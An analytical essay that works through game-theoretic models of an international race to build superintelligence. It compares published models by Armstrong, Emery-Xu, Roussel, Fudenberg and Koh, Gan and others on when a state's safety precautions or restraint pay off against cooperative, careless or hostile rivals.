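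Even a government that fears defeat above all else should accept such a policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who reason like the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. These officials have a very high W in the formula, which gives them a reason to refuse delay but not to refuse a precaution that causes no delay.

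The cancellation also weakens the claim that safety is especially urgent against a self-destructive rival. The state's care matters only if the state wins, so in this model the gain is still 0.15. It may even be smaller, because a rival that skips precautions probably moves faster. If that lowered P to 0.4, the gain would be 0.12.

Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one side builds superintelligence, but they acknowledge that the loser might carry on. If both systems eventually run and their failures are independent, the world escapes catastrophe with probability s × r. The state's care then matters even if it loses the race, so the safety policy gains more: 0.28 against the cooperative rival, 0.19 against the adversary and 0.17 against the self-destructive one. Safety remains dominant. The self-destructive rival's carelessness was supposed to make safety urgent, but the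 gain is smallest against that rival because making one system safe helps less when the other is likely to fail.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a more detailed model, in which the follower starts six months behind the leader and accumulates safety knowledge half as fast. The leader normally spends 50% of its computing power on making AI more capable, 5% on safety and the rest on serving customers. Moving computing power from customers to safety, so that safety gets 25%, reduces revenue without slowing the leader down. This lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 57% if the first country to finish can end the danger from both programmes. If the follower also runs its programme to completion, the chance is about 99% with or without the extra safety work. These figures describe a very dangerous scenario and are not forecasts, but they show that the benefit of safety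 work can depend heavily on whether the winner can end the danger from the loser's AI.

Safety work does more good if the rival can use it too. Rendall and colleagues argue that even research by one country could make every country's AI safer, because no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. They recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing raises r in the formula. If the policy raised the self-destructive rival's r from 0.60 to 0.65, L would rise by 0.14, and at P = 0.5 the state would gain 0.07 on top of its 0.15.

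Gan finds that the benefit of sharing safety progress depends on the leader's speed. When the leader slows down and the follower runs to completion, the chance of catastrophe is 90%, but it drops to 35% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. If the leader races at full speed, the same sharing only reduces the chance of catastrophe from 99% to 94%.

### How much speed a state can afford to lose

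Now suppose that the policy lowers P from P₀ to P₁. The state's payoff is L + P₀(V₀ − L) without the policy and L + P₁(V₁ − L) with it. Leaving resource cost aside, the policy is at least as good as the alternative if

P₁(V₁ − L) ≥ P₀(V₀ − L).

The difference between V and L is what the state gains by winning instead of losing. If V₀ is greater than L, rearranging the condition gives the largest proportional fall in P that the state can accept:

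(V₁ − V₀) / (V₁ − L).

The numerator is how much the policy improves a victory, and the denominator is how much more that improved victory is worth than a defeat.

| Rival | V₀ − L | V₁ − L | Largest tolerable fall in P | Lowest acceptable P, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | −0.11 | 0.19 | No limit | 0 |
| Self-destructive | 0.87 | 1.17 | 26% | 0.37 |
| Adversarial | 1.275 | 1.575 | 19% | 0.40 |

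Against the cooperative rival, the state can give up any amount of its chance of winning for safety and still benefit, because at its old level of safety it would be better off losing. Victory with a 15% risk of catastrophe is worth 0.55, and defeat by a careful and friendly rival is worth 0.66. Even a policy that eliminated the state's chance of winning would raise its payoff from 0.605 to 0.66. Few governments would reason this way about a rival, but the result follows from the assumption that the rival is both safer and harmless.

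A state that doesn't know which of the three rivals it faces can still treat safety as dominant if P falls by no more than 19%, the limit for an adversarial rival and the strictest of the three. Because the limit is proportional, a state with a lower initial P can give up fewer percentage points. It can give up 9.5 points if it starts at 0.50, but only 3.8 if it starts at 0.20.

Take a policy that cuts P from 0.50 to 0.45, a fall of 10%.

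| Rival | Payoff without the policy | Payoff with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.605 | 0.746 | 0.141 |
| Self-destructive | 0.115 | 0.207 | 0.092 |
| Adversarial | −0.088 | −0.016 | 0.071 |

Safety is still strictly dominant, but its resource cost must now be below 0.071 instead of 0.15. Speed cost and resource cost both reduce the same margin, so a state can't judge either one alone. The gains now also differ between rivals, because each lost point of P replaces a chance of victory with a chance of defeat by that rival.

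Scott Alexander's figures on Astral Codex Ten put the delay from testing rules and related measures at three to six days. If each week of delay lowered the country's P by one percentage point, which is only a guess, the rules would lower it by less than one point, well within the 19% limit. A national delay of six weeks would lower P from 0.50 to 0.44 and still stay within the limit. A delay would reach the limit after nine and a half weeks, so a one-year pause would far exceed it.

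Roussel and colleagues assume that safety reduces capability, which lowers a state's chance of winning by far more than that. When one side races and the other pauses, the racer's odds of winning are multiplied by e^B, where B is the difference in their safety levels divided by σ, a measure of technological uncertainty. The paper applies this only to pausing and racing, but extending it to a state that is level with its rival and raises s by 0.10 gives a P of 0.45 when σ is 0.5 and 0.38 when σ is 0.2. The second figure is a fall of about 24% from 0.5, which is too large for the policy to be worthwhile against the adversary. The paper's charts use a σ of 0.1 or 0.2, so anyone who accepts its account of how safety slows a state down should not expect this policy to be dominant. But the loss of capability is an assumption, and it fits a deliberate slowdown better than it fits testing or research.

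A delay may cause some harm that P does not capture. Gan simulates a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk would exceed a ceiling. For the leader considered alone, the chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. With the follower racing, however, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%. The leader still finishes first, but the rule slows it late in the race, when AI is most capable. The follower therefore draws almost level and runs its own dangerous systems for longer before the race ends. Its contribution to the total rises from 13 percentage points to 47. A state that wants to slow down should therefore consider the timing of the delay as well as its length.

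### What capability is worth

By the same formula, a gain in capability that raises P by ten percentage points is worth 0.1 × (V − L), because it turns a tenth of the state's possible races from defeats into victories.

| Rival | Ten points of P without the safety policy | Ten points of P with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | −0.011 | 0.019 |
| Self-destructive | 0.087 | 0.117 |
| Adversarial | 0.128 | 0.158 |

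For a state that already has the safety policy, a capability programme that adds ten points is worth about eight times as much against the adversary as against the cooperative rival. Adopting the programme is dominant if it costs less than 0.019, and rejecting it is dominant if it costs more than 0.158. Between those thresholds, the right decision depends on the rival's intentions, which the state must again estimate.

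Advice to "do both" has the same weakness. Suppose that safety and capability programmes each lower the state's payoff by 0.05, and that safety does not slow the state down. Against the cooperative rival, the state's net gain is 0.10 from safety alone and 0.069 from both programmes together. Against the adversary, it is 0.10 from safety alone and 0.208 from both. The best package therefore includes safety against either rival, but capability only against the adversary.

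The safety policy and a ten-point increase in P each add 0.03 to the value of the other against every rival. Against the cooperative rival, the safety policy changes the value of the increase in P from negative to positive. Without the policy, a careless state that increases its capability makes itself worse off, because it becomes more likely to win with a system more dangerous than the rival's.

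If the state can afford only one programme and the two cost the same, safety is the better choice against all three rivals. It gains the state 0.15 against each, while raising P by ten points without the safety policy gains at most 0.128. If the capability programme instead raises P by about 12 points or more, it beats safety against the adversarial rival but still does harm against the cooperative one.

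### How the limit moves with the assumptions

The worse a catastrophe would be, the more speed a state should be willing to give up for safety when its rival is adversarial, but this is hardly true when the rival is self-destructive.

| C | Tolerable fall in P, self-destructive rival | Tolerable fall in P, adversarial rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 14% |
| 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 5 | 27% | 32% |
| 10 | 28% | 46% |

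A higher C makes the state's own safety more valuable, but it also makes it more important to keep a reckless rival from winning. With the assumed numbers, the tolerable fall against the self-destructive rival is 0.10(1 + C) / (0.47 + 0.35C), where 0.10 is the improvement in the state's own safety and 0.35 is the gap between its improved safety and the rival's. As C grows, this rises towards 0.10/0.35, or about 29%. However terrible the catastrophe, a state shouldn't give up more than 29% of its chance of winning to make its own system ten points safer if the rival's system is 35 points more dangerous than that.

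The adversary is as safe as the state was before the policy, so the gap is only 0.10, and the tolerable fall keeps rising towards 100%. When C is above about 3.6, the self-destructive rival sets the limit instead of the adversary. Someone who believes a catastrophe would be many times worse than subjugation should therefore worry more about a careless rival than a hostile one when deciding how far to slow down.

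The same reversal happens if the self-destructive rival is more reckless than the table assumes. If C is 2 again and r is 0.4, this rival's victory probably ends in catastrophe, losing to it is worth −0.88, and the tolerable fall is 17%. The self-destructive rival sets the limit instead of the adversary when r drops below about 0.46.

Dread of defeat lowers the limit further. Taken literally, "Better dead than Red" means that a safe victory for the adversary is worse than a catastrophe, so 1 − W is less than −C. If C is 2, W must be above 3. At W = 3, the state can tolerate a 10.5% fall in P against the adversary, so the policy that cuts P from 0.50 to 0.45, a 10% fall, barely passes. It fails once W exceeds about 3.2. A government that prefers catastrophe to the adversary's safe victory also has no reason to share its safety research with the adversary, since it would rather the adversary's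 AI failed.

The limit doesn't depend on P itself, which helps because a state seldom knows its chances of winning. It only needs to know the proportion by which the policy would reduce them.

### Rivals the three cases leave out

A government can be both hostile and careless. Combining the adversary's W of 1.5 with the self-destructive rival's r of 0.60 gives a reckless adversary, and losing to it is worth −1.1. Against this rival, the state can tolerate a fall in P of up to 15%, a lower limit than for any of the three original rivals. The policy that cuts P to 0.45 is still worth adopting, with a gain of 0.053. But a policy that cut P by 17% would leave the state worse off against a reckless adversary, even though it would be dominant if the only possible rivals were the original three.

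A careful adversary (r = 0.95, W = 1.5) is a less demanding case. Losing to it is worth −0.575, and the tolerable fall is 21%. Defeat is slightly less bad because the adversary's greater care lowers the risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that preferred catastrophe to subjugation would fear the careful adversary more than the less careful one.

Rivals can also change. Patell and Guest, who consider how foreign governments might view the United States, point out that a state's aims shift as its leaders are replaced or change their minds, and that others may expect overwhelming power to corrupt it. Suppose that a cooperative rival has some chance of turning into a careful adversary after it wins. If the chance is above about 9%, the state no longer does better by losing, and there is a limit to the fall in P it can accept. If the chance is 25%, it can accept a fall of 60%. The limit is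 never stricter than it would be against the worst of the possible rivals, because the value of losing is an average across them. A policy that passes against the careful adversary therefore also passes against a cooperative rival that may become one.

Another possibility is that the rival isn't racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, although they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. If the rival stays out of the race, P is close to 1. The safety policy is then worth nearly 0.30, twice its value in an even race, and a programme to raise P is worth almost nothing because P can hardly go any higher.

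The hardest rival to recognise is an adversary that pretends to be cooperative. Patell and Guest describe how an aggressive state could feign restraint until it had a decisive advantage and then break its word. Recent agreements between the US and China would not expose such a state, because a sincere partner and a patient adversary could both have made them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that September's agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents came with a promise of faster work on military crisis communications. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with November's understanding on human control of military AI.

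A rival that hides its hostile intentions has the same effect on the payoffs as an open adversary. If its safety measures are genuine, the careful adversary's limit of 21% applies, and if they are for show, the limit is 19%. A state whose policy is within the limit for an open adversary therefore doesn't need to know the rival's true intentions, as long as it correctly estimates how much the policy reduces its chance of winning. But a rival that hides its intentions may also hide its progress. A state that believes its policy lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 45% would think it was well within the limit. If a rival that cuts corners has secretly sprinted ahead and already pushed P below about 0.26, losing the same five points exceeds the 19% limit, and the policy is no longer the better choice.

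## Why published models of the AI race disagree about restraint

In the worked example, a safety policy that did not slow the state down was best against every rival, and one that did slow it down remained best until it reduced the state's chance of winning by about a fifth. Published models of the AI race reach much more varied conclusions. In some, a state should race whatever its rival does. In others, it should copy its rival, and in a few it should hold back even if the rival races. The models disagree partly because most of them deal with larger steps than testing rules, such as slowing down or pausing, and partly because they make different assumptions about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing, whose AI could cause one, and how much holding back reduces a state's chance of winning.

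### Cutting corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) introduced the model that many later ones extend. In it, several teams race to build the first AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. Enmity plays the same role as the winner's advantage, so W can stand for both.

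Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader's safety level is s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − 0.2. Winning is then worth almost s − 0.2 to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − W). The follower therefore gains by undercutting the leader whenever s is above 0.2/W. When W is 1, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.2 to stay in front, and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. When W is 0.5, the leader can choose 0.4, and when W is 0.2 or less, it can take every precaution and still win.

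Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. If W is 1 and two teams' capabilities can lie between 0 and 2, the model gives no risk of disaster when neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability. It is 42% when both teams know both capabilities, because teams that discover they are close will undercut each other on safety.

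Some of this pessimism comes from the value the model assigns to a disaster. In the earlier formula, this means C is 0, so a disaster is no worse than a safe victory by the most hated rival. When W is 1, a team that expects to lose can only gain by gambling. Complete safety is dominant only for a team with a lead of more than 1, whose rival could drop every precaution and still not catch up.

Because W matters so much, sharing the prize makes the race safer. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to give part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner gives away half, and the developers value that money 80% as much as their own. The effective enmity then falls from 1 to 0.56, and a leader that is 0.2 ahead raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.36.

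*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps C at 0 but lets luck affect who wins. A state's chance of winning depends on the gap between the two scores multiplied by a number m, called decisiveness. The weaker side often wins when m is low, but the slightest lead decides the race when m is very high. The paper's payoff function implies that two states that know they are equally capable will both choose a safety level of 2/(mW), up to a maximum of 1. If W is 0.9, they choose complete safety when m is 2, 0.44 when m is 5, and 0.22 when m is 10.

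In this model, complete safety can even be dominant. For two equally capable states, it is the best choice whatever the rival does if m is below about 1.3. At that level, a state that dropped every precaution would beat a completely safe rival only 78% of the time, which is too small an advantage to justify the risk. A low m can therefore make restraint dominant without any change in how bad a disaster is.

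The uncertainty in the paper's title is about capability, not intentions. A state may not know how advanced its rival is, but both states know W exactly. Learning each other's capability can make the race safer, because a state that finds itself hopelessly behind may stop cutting corners. It can also make the race more dangerous, because two states that find themselves level may cut more corners. In the paper's main simulation, public knowledge of capability is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is higher.

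Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its own force. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The mistake was about Soviet capabilities rather than intentions.

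A government that doesn't know whether its rival is cooperative or adversarial can't use a model of this kind to decide how to act. The model's results still suggest that the difference matters, since states never choose more safety when W is higher, whatever they know about capability. Behaviour also depends on hostility in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy a risky technology. If the competitors are only moderately adversarial, the state that is behind does not use the technology unless it catches up.

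### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

A model that leaves catastrophe out of the payoffs can easily become a prisoner's dilemma. Catalini and colleagues leave it out, reasoning that defeat is an immediate danger and misaligned AI a future one. They measure a state's security only by its capability relative to its rival's. If alignment work slows capability, a state that does more of it therefore loses security whenever its rival keeps racing. They warn that the resulting race is dangerous for everyone, but because the security that each state maximises doesn't include this danger, a greater danger would not change either state's choice.

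A model that leaves out the risk of disaster can make a race look like deadlock, in which each side would rather both race than both hold back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players get 2 each in a round if both act unsafely and 1 each if both act safely. Over the whole race, two players who always act safely expect 59 each. Two who never act safely expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%, both players do better if both always act safely, although acting unsafely still yields more in each round.

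The model by Abraham and colleagues includes both the prize and the danger. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still finishes first with probability x, which is below 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c. The state's expected payoffs are as follows.

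| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **State keeps to baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **State accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace raises the state's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. This raises the state's expected payoff by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating also lowers it by c. If the gain exceeds c, accelerating is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than c, the state does better to match a careful rival, and the game is a trust game.

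If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the gain is 1.6. When c is 1, the state gets 6.6 from racing alone, 6 from mutual restraint, 5 from mutual racing and 3.4 from restraint alone, which is the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, it still gets 6 from mutual restraint, but 4.6 from racing alone, 3 from mutual racing and 1.4 from restraint alone, which is the payoff order of a trust game.

Restraint is never dominant here, however large c is. If the rival accelerates, the state loses c whether or not it accelerates too, because one racer is enough to impose the full loss on both. Since c is subtracted in both cells of the right-hand column, it cancels, and accelerating leaves the state 1.6 better off even if c is 1,000.

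Despite this result, restraint can be the better bet even when the state is unsure of its rival. If the state assigns probability q to its rival keeping to the baseline pace whatever the state does, restraint is the better bet when q is at least (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. In the example, the state must be 53% sure of its rival when c is 3, but only 10% sure when c is 16 and 1% sure when c is 160. The worse the catastrophe, the less sure the state needs to be, though it still needs some information about its rival.

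One of the two assumptions that keep restraint from dominating is that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues list this among the points that later work could change. Suppose the danger lowered each country's payoff by 3 with one racer and by 5 with two. Joining a race would then gain the state 1.6 but lose it 2, and restraint would be its best choice whatever the rival did.

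The other assumption is that caution always slows a country down. If it didn't, x would be 0.5 and the baseline pace would be weakly dominant, meaning better against a careful rival and no worse against a racing one. If caution made a country more likely to be first, restraint would be strictly dominant. The RAND paper describes this as unrealistic, but says accidents could provoke a public backlash and stall development. OpenAI's stoppages in 2026 make that less far-fetched.

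In a second version of the model, AGI may arrive in any of many rounds, and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Mutual restraint can then be stable even when c is 1, provided that a careful country earns more before AGI arrives than it would by abandoning restraint. It needs to earn only 0.07 more per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but 0.6 more if the chance is 50%. These returns therefore support restraint mainly while AGI still looks distant.

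### How likely doom must be

The dispute over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game is often about numbers. In a simple model, each state either builds superintelligence or does not. If nobody builds, both get 0. A state that builds first and keeps control of its AI gets 1. With probability p, the first AI instead causes a catastrophe that leaves everyone C worse off than if nobody had built.

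Building alone is worth (1 − p) − pC, which is more than 0 only if p is below

1/(1 + C).

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, C is 9 and the crossover is 10%. The crossover is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. Below the crossover, each state does better by building whatever the other does, and the two face a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each state prefers to hold back if the other does, so they are in a trust game. How much a state fears losing does not affect the crossover, because a state that builds alone can't lose.

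Calling the race a prisoner's dilemma therefore implies that p is low or C is modest. Some writers who call it a trust game, such as Katzke and Futerman, also count war between the great powers among the dangers of racing.

Restraint still doesn't dominate in the build-or-stop game, for the same reason as in the RAND model. If the rival builds, the world faces the same risk p whatever the state does, and building at least gives the state a chance of winning.

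That changes if the winner's AI can't protect the world from the loser's. Suppose that every AI has its own, independent probability p of causing doom, and that losing is as bad as winning is good. A state that builds alongside its rival then adds a second source of danger. If the rival builds, holding back is better once p exceeds 1/C, or about 11% when C is 9. The game is now a trust game only when p is between 10% and 11%, and above that restraint is dominant. But fear of losing now matters, and if losing is five times as bad as winning is good, restraint is dominant only when p exceeds 43%.

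Emery-Xu and colleagues seem to find the opposite, because states in their model choose less safety as the loser contributes more to the risk. But the loser contributes differently in the two models. Their model divides a single risk between winner and loser, so each state's own care has less effect on it. In the build-or-stop game, the loser's AI adds a new risk, which a state can remove by not building.

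### When a state should pause even if its rival races

Roussel and colleagues do find conditions in which a pause is best against a racing rival. In their model, the source of the worked example's payoff formula, a state that races at a safety level s of 0.85 while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by

k = e^(0.15/σ),

where σ is their measure of technological uncertainty. Let P be the state's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. Pausing is at least as good as racing against a pausing rival if

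C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − 1/k)/(1 − s) − 1,

and against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(1 − P)(k − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

For two states that are level, so that P is 0.5, the formulas give these thresholds.

| W | σ | Pause against a pausing rival once C reaches | Pause against a racing rival once C reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The second threshold is so much higher because pausing while a rival races greatly reduces a state's chance of winning. When σ is 0.1, k is about 4.5, and pausing alone cuts that chance from 50% to 18%. When σ is 0.2, it falls only to 32%.

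Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. In their formulas, σ also determines how much a racer gains, and therefore how much a state loses by pausing. It is the inverse of m, the decisiveness parameter in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, so values of 0.1 and 0.2 for σ correspond to values of 10 and 5 for m. Both groups find that a race becomes more dangerous as small advantages become more decisive.

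The thresholds divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call four strategic worlds. With two level states, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, they look like this:

- **Preemption:** When C is below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- **Trust:** When C is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does best to copy the other.
- **Safe Harmony:** When C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

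The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. The leader pauses, and the laggard takes the opportunity to race. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice, with W and σ as before. It should pause against any rival once C reaches about 1, but the laggard will race against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.7. If C is 2 for both states, restraint is therefore dominant for the leader and racing is dominant for the laggard.

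Among level states, only those in the Trust world need to predict what their rival will do. That world covers a wide range of values when σ is 0.1, but only 0.8 to 2.2 when σ is 0.2. Whether a government needs to know its rival's intentions can therefore depend on the technical question of how much speed it gives up by pausing.

The case for pausing alone depends on an unusual definition of a pause. A paused state can still win the race in this model, and if it does, its AI never causes a catastrophe. A pause therefore reduces the danger while the rival races by replacing some of the rival's risky victories with the state's own safe ones.

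If pausing meant giving up all chance of winning, a racing rival would always win, and the state would face the same 15% risk of catastrophe as in a mutual race, but with no chance of winning. Racing would then be the better reply however high C was, as long as winning brought any advantage. The thresholds of 8.9 and 2.2 therefore fit a slow, perfectly safe programme better than a complete halt.

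It is also hard to tell what value of C a government holds. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national safety institutes. In one poll, 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. But a person can believe that without having decided how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good victory would be. At parity with σ at 0.1, a state that considers catastrophe twice as bad as victory is good is in the Trust world, while a state that considers it ten times as bad is in Safe Harmony.

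### Whether shared ruin deters a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contains the bleakest result of all: a larger catastrophe does nothing to discourage a state from deploying its AI first. The model concerns the end of a race. The first state to deploy pays a cost I. With probability s its AI is safe and has a value v, of which the other state receives a share f. With probability 1 − s, both states suffer C, measured in the same units as v. The leader's expected payoff is

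s(1 − f)v − (1 − s)C − I,

and the follower's is

sfv − (1 − s)C.

The term for ruin is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. The state prefers to lead whenever v is above I/(s(1 − 2f)), which doesn't contain C.

A state can prefer leading to following even when it expects deployment to leave it worse off. The leader's expected payoff is positive only if v is above (I + (1 − s)C)/(s(1 − f)). Suppose s is 0.85, I is 1 and the follower gets nothing. A state then prefers leading to following once v exceeds 1.2, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when v exceeds 2.9 if C is 10, or 18.8 if C is 100. The range between 1.2 and this higher threshold widens as C grows. The paper calls this range the "suicide region", in which a state rushes to deploy an AI that it expects to do more harm than good.

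The same cancellation removes c from the right-hand column of the RAND matrix. According to the paper, the difference arises because Abraham and colleagues consider states that have yet to decide whether to race, whereas here the race is already under way and each side assumes the other will accelerate. The bleak result therefore depends on what each state believes about its rival. In the suicide region, a state that was sure its rival would not deploy would do better to wait, as in a trust game, because it would get 0 by waiting and less than 0 by deploying.

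Ruin drops out of the decision to lead only if the two sides' AI systems are equally safe. If the state's system is safer than its rival's, leading brings an extra benefit of C times the difference in safety, which the paper calls the "saviour premium". With C at 10, a state with a safety level of 0.85 and a rival at 0.60 has a premium of 2.5. That exceeds the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy first even if its AI were worthless. If the rival's level is 0.95, the premium is negative, and v has to be twice as high before the state prefers to lead. The worse the catastrophe, the more a state's decision depends on which side's system it believes is safer. If each side believes its own is safer, both have more reason to hurry.

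Sharing the prize can eliminate the suicide region. If C is 10 and the follower receives 40% of the value, a state prefers to lead only when v exceeds 5.9, and deployment already has a positive expected payoff at that point.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about deterrence. In their model, a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing. Two firms continuously choose how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster becomes possible that would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's.

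Both firms can race perpetually, or they can pace each other permanently, advancing no faster than safety. Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the "effective hazard". The actual rate of disaster can rise as the race goes on, and the effective hazard is the constant rate that would make racing worth the same. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium, and if it is above (1 − g)α, only pacing is. Between these cutoffs, either can be an equilibrium, as in a trust game. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

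Ruin doesn't cancel out here because the leader controls the danger. Only the most advanced AI creates risk, so a leader at the safety threshold can avoid all of it by slowing to the speed of safety research, even while its rival races to catch up. The leader loses part of its lead but gains a period without danger. When the hazard is above the higher cutoff, this trade is worthwhile even against a rival that never slows down. A state in the suicide region can't avoid the danger by slowing down, because its rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous AI.

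Restraint is not a dominant strategy for every firm. In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. A leader whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety may also keep racing, because it would have to pause for a long time before the danger ended. In the middle range, pacing also depends on how soon each firm can see what the other has built.

Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximising firms and say only that they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. One reason for caution is that their firms gain when both advance equally, since α is greater than β, whereas a government that judges its security by its position relative to its rival might gain nothing from equal progress. The model also has no final victory, because a firm that falls behind keeps earning profits until a disaster happens, although it can catch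 up only if the leader slows down. However, a government would lose far more than profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that caring about such losses makes pacing easier to support.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of a race comes from the prize and how much from each competitor bearing only part of the danger it creates. In the main scenario, three racing companies go from automating software work to surpassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize before the other cause closes more than 90% of the gap between these two risks. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% in a scenario where racing carries a 25% risk.

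These percentages depend on Gan's assumption about speed, which is that racing companies put half of their computing power into research on more capable AI. Gan sets the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour, and therefore attributes to the contest any speed that the other causes don't explain. Still, the finding agrees with the earlier models, in which a smaller prize for the winner almost always makes restraint easier. Gan also finds that restraint by one company achieves far less than a rule that binds all three, because the company's rivals slow down only partially.

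### The assumption behind each result

The models use "restraint" for different things, from full precautions to a complete halt, so the middle column refers to each model's own version.

| Model | Can restraint dominate? | Assumption responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Only for a leader that no rival could catch, even by dropping every precaution | The higher score always wins, and a disaster is no worse than the worst defeat |
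| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Yes, if luck largely decides the race | Cutting corners may do little to improve a state's chance of winning |
| Catalini and colleagues | No, if alignment work slows a state down | Security depends on relative capability, with no term for catastrophe |
| Abraham and colleagues | No | One racer already imposes the full cost on both countries |
| Build-or-stop game | Only if the loser's AI could also cause doom | A state that doesn't build can't win or reduce the danger from its rival |
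| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, if C is high enough | A paused state can still win, and its victory is always safe |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | No, once the AI is valuable enough to deploy | The rival is about to deploy an AI that is equally dangerous |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Not for a firm that is behind, though high risk can make a leader slow down against a rival that always races | The leader's progress determines the danger, and slowing down is reversible |

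## Checking whether a state's choice changes what its rival does

In the worked example, a safety policy that cut the state's chance of winning from 50% to 45% was the better choice against each of the three rivals. This comparison ignores any effect the policy has on the rival's behaviour. A government that slows down may reassure a nervous rival or tempt an aggressive one. A policy that is best against each rival can still be a mistake if it makes the state more likely to face the worst one.

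### Jeffrey's disarmament example

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey made this point with an example about nuclear weapons in "Dominance, and a Fallacy", a section in the first chapter of *The Logic of Decision*. In it, a nation must decide whether to arm, knowing that its rival will do the same. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* assigns numbers to the outcomes.

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
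| **Arm** | −100 | 0 |
| **Disarm** | −50 | 50 |

War is worse when both sides have nuclear weapons, and peace is worse with them because they can cause accidents. The payoff from disarming is 50 higher in both war and peace, so disarming strictly dominates arming. A believer in deterrence would still arm, because they think nuclear weapons make war less likely. Suppose the chance of war is 10% if the nation arms and 80% if it disarms. Arming then has an expected value of 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and disarming has an expected value of 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30. Arming is therefore the better choice, even though it is strictly dominated.

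Dominance reasoning works only if the choice doesn't change the probabilities of the columns. Titelbaum also describes a student who reasons that he shouldn't study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. The student has forgotten that studying affects whether he passes.

The example doesn't prove that nations should arm, because the result depends on how much disarming raises the chance of war. War is 100 worse than peace in either row, so disarming is better unless it raises that chance by more than 50 percentage points, and in the example it raises it by 70. Two people could agree on every value in the table, and agree that nuclear weapons deter, but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how strongly the weapons deter.

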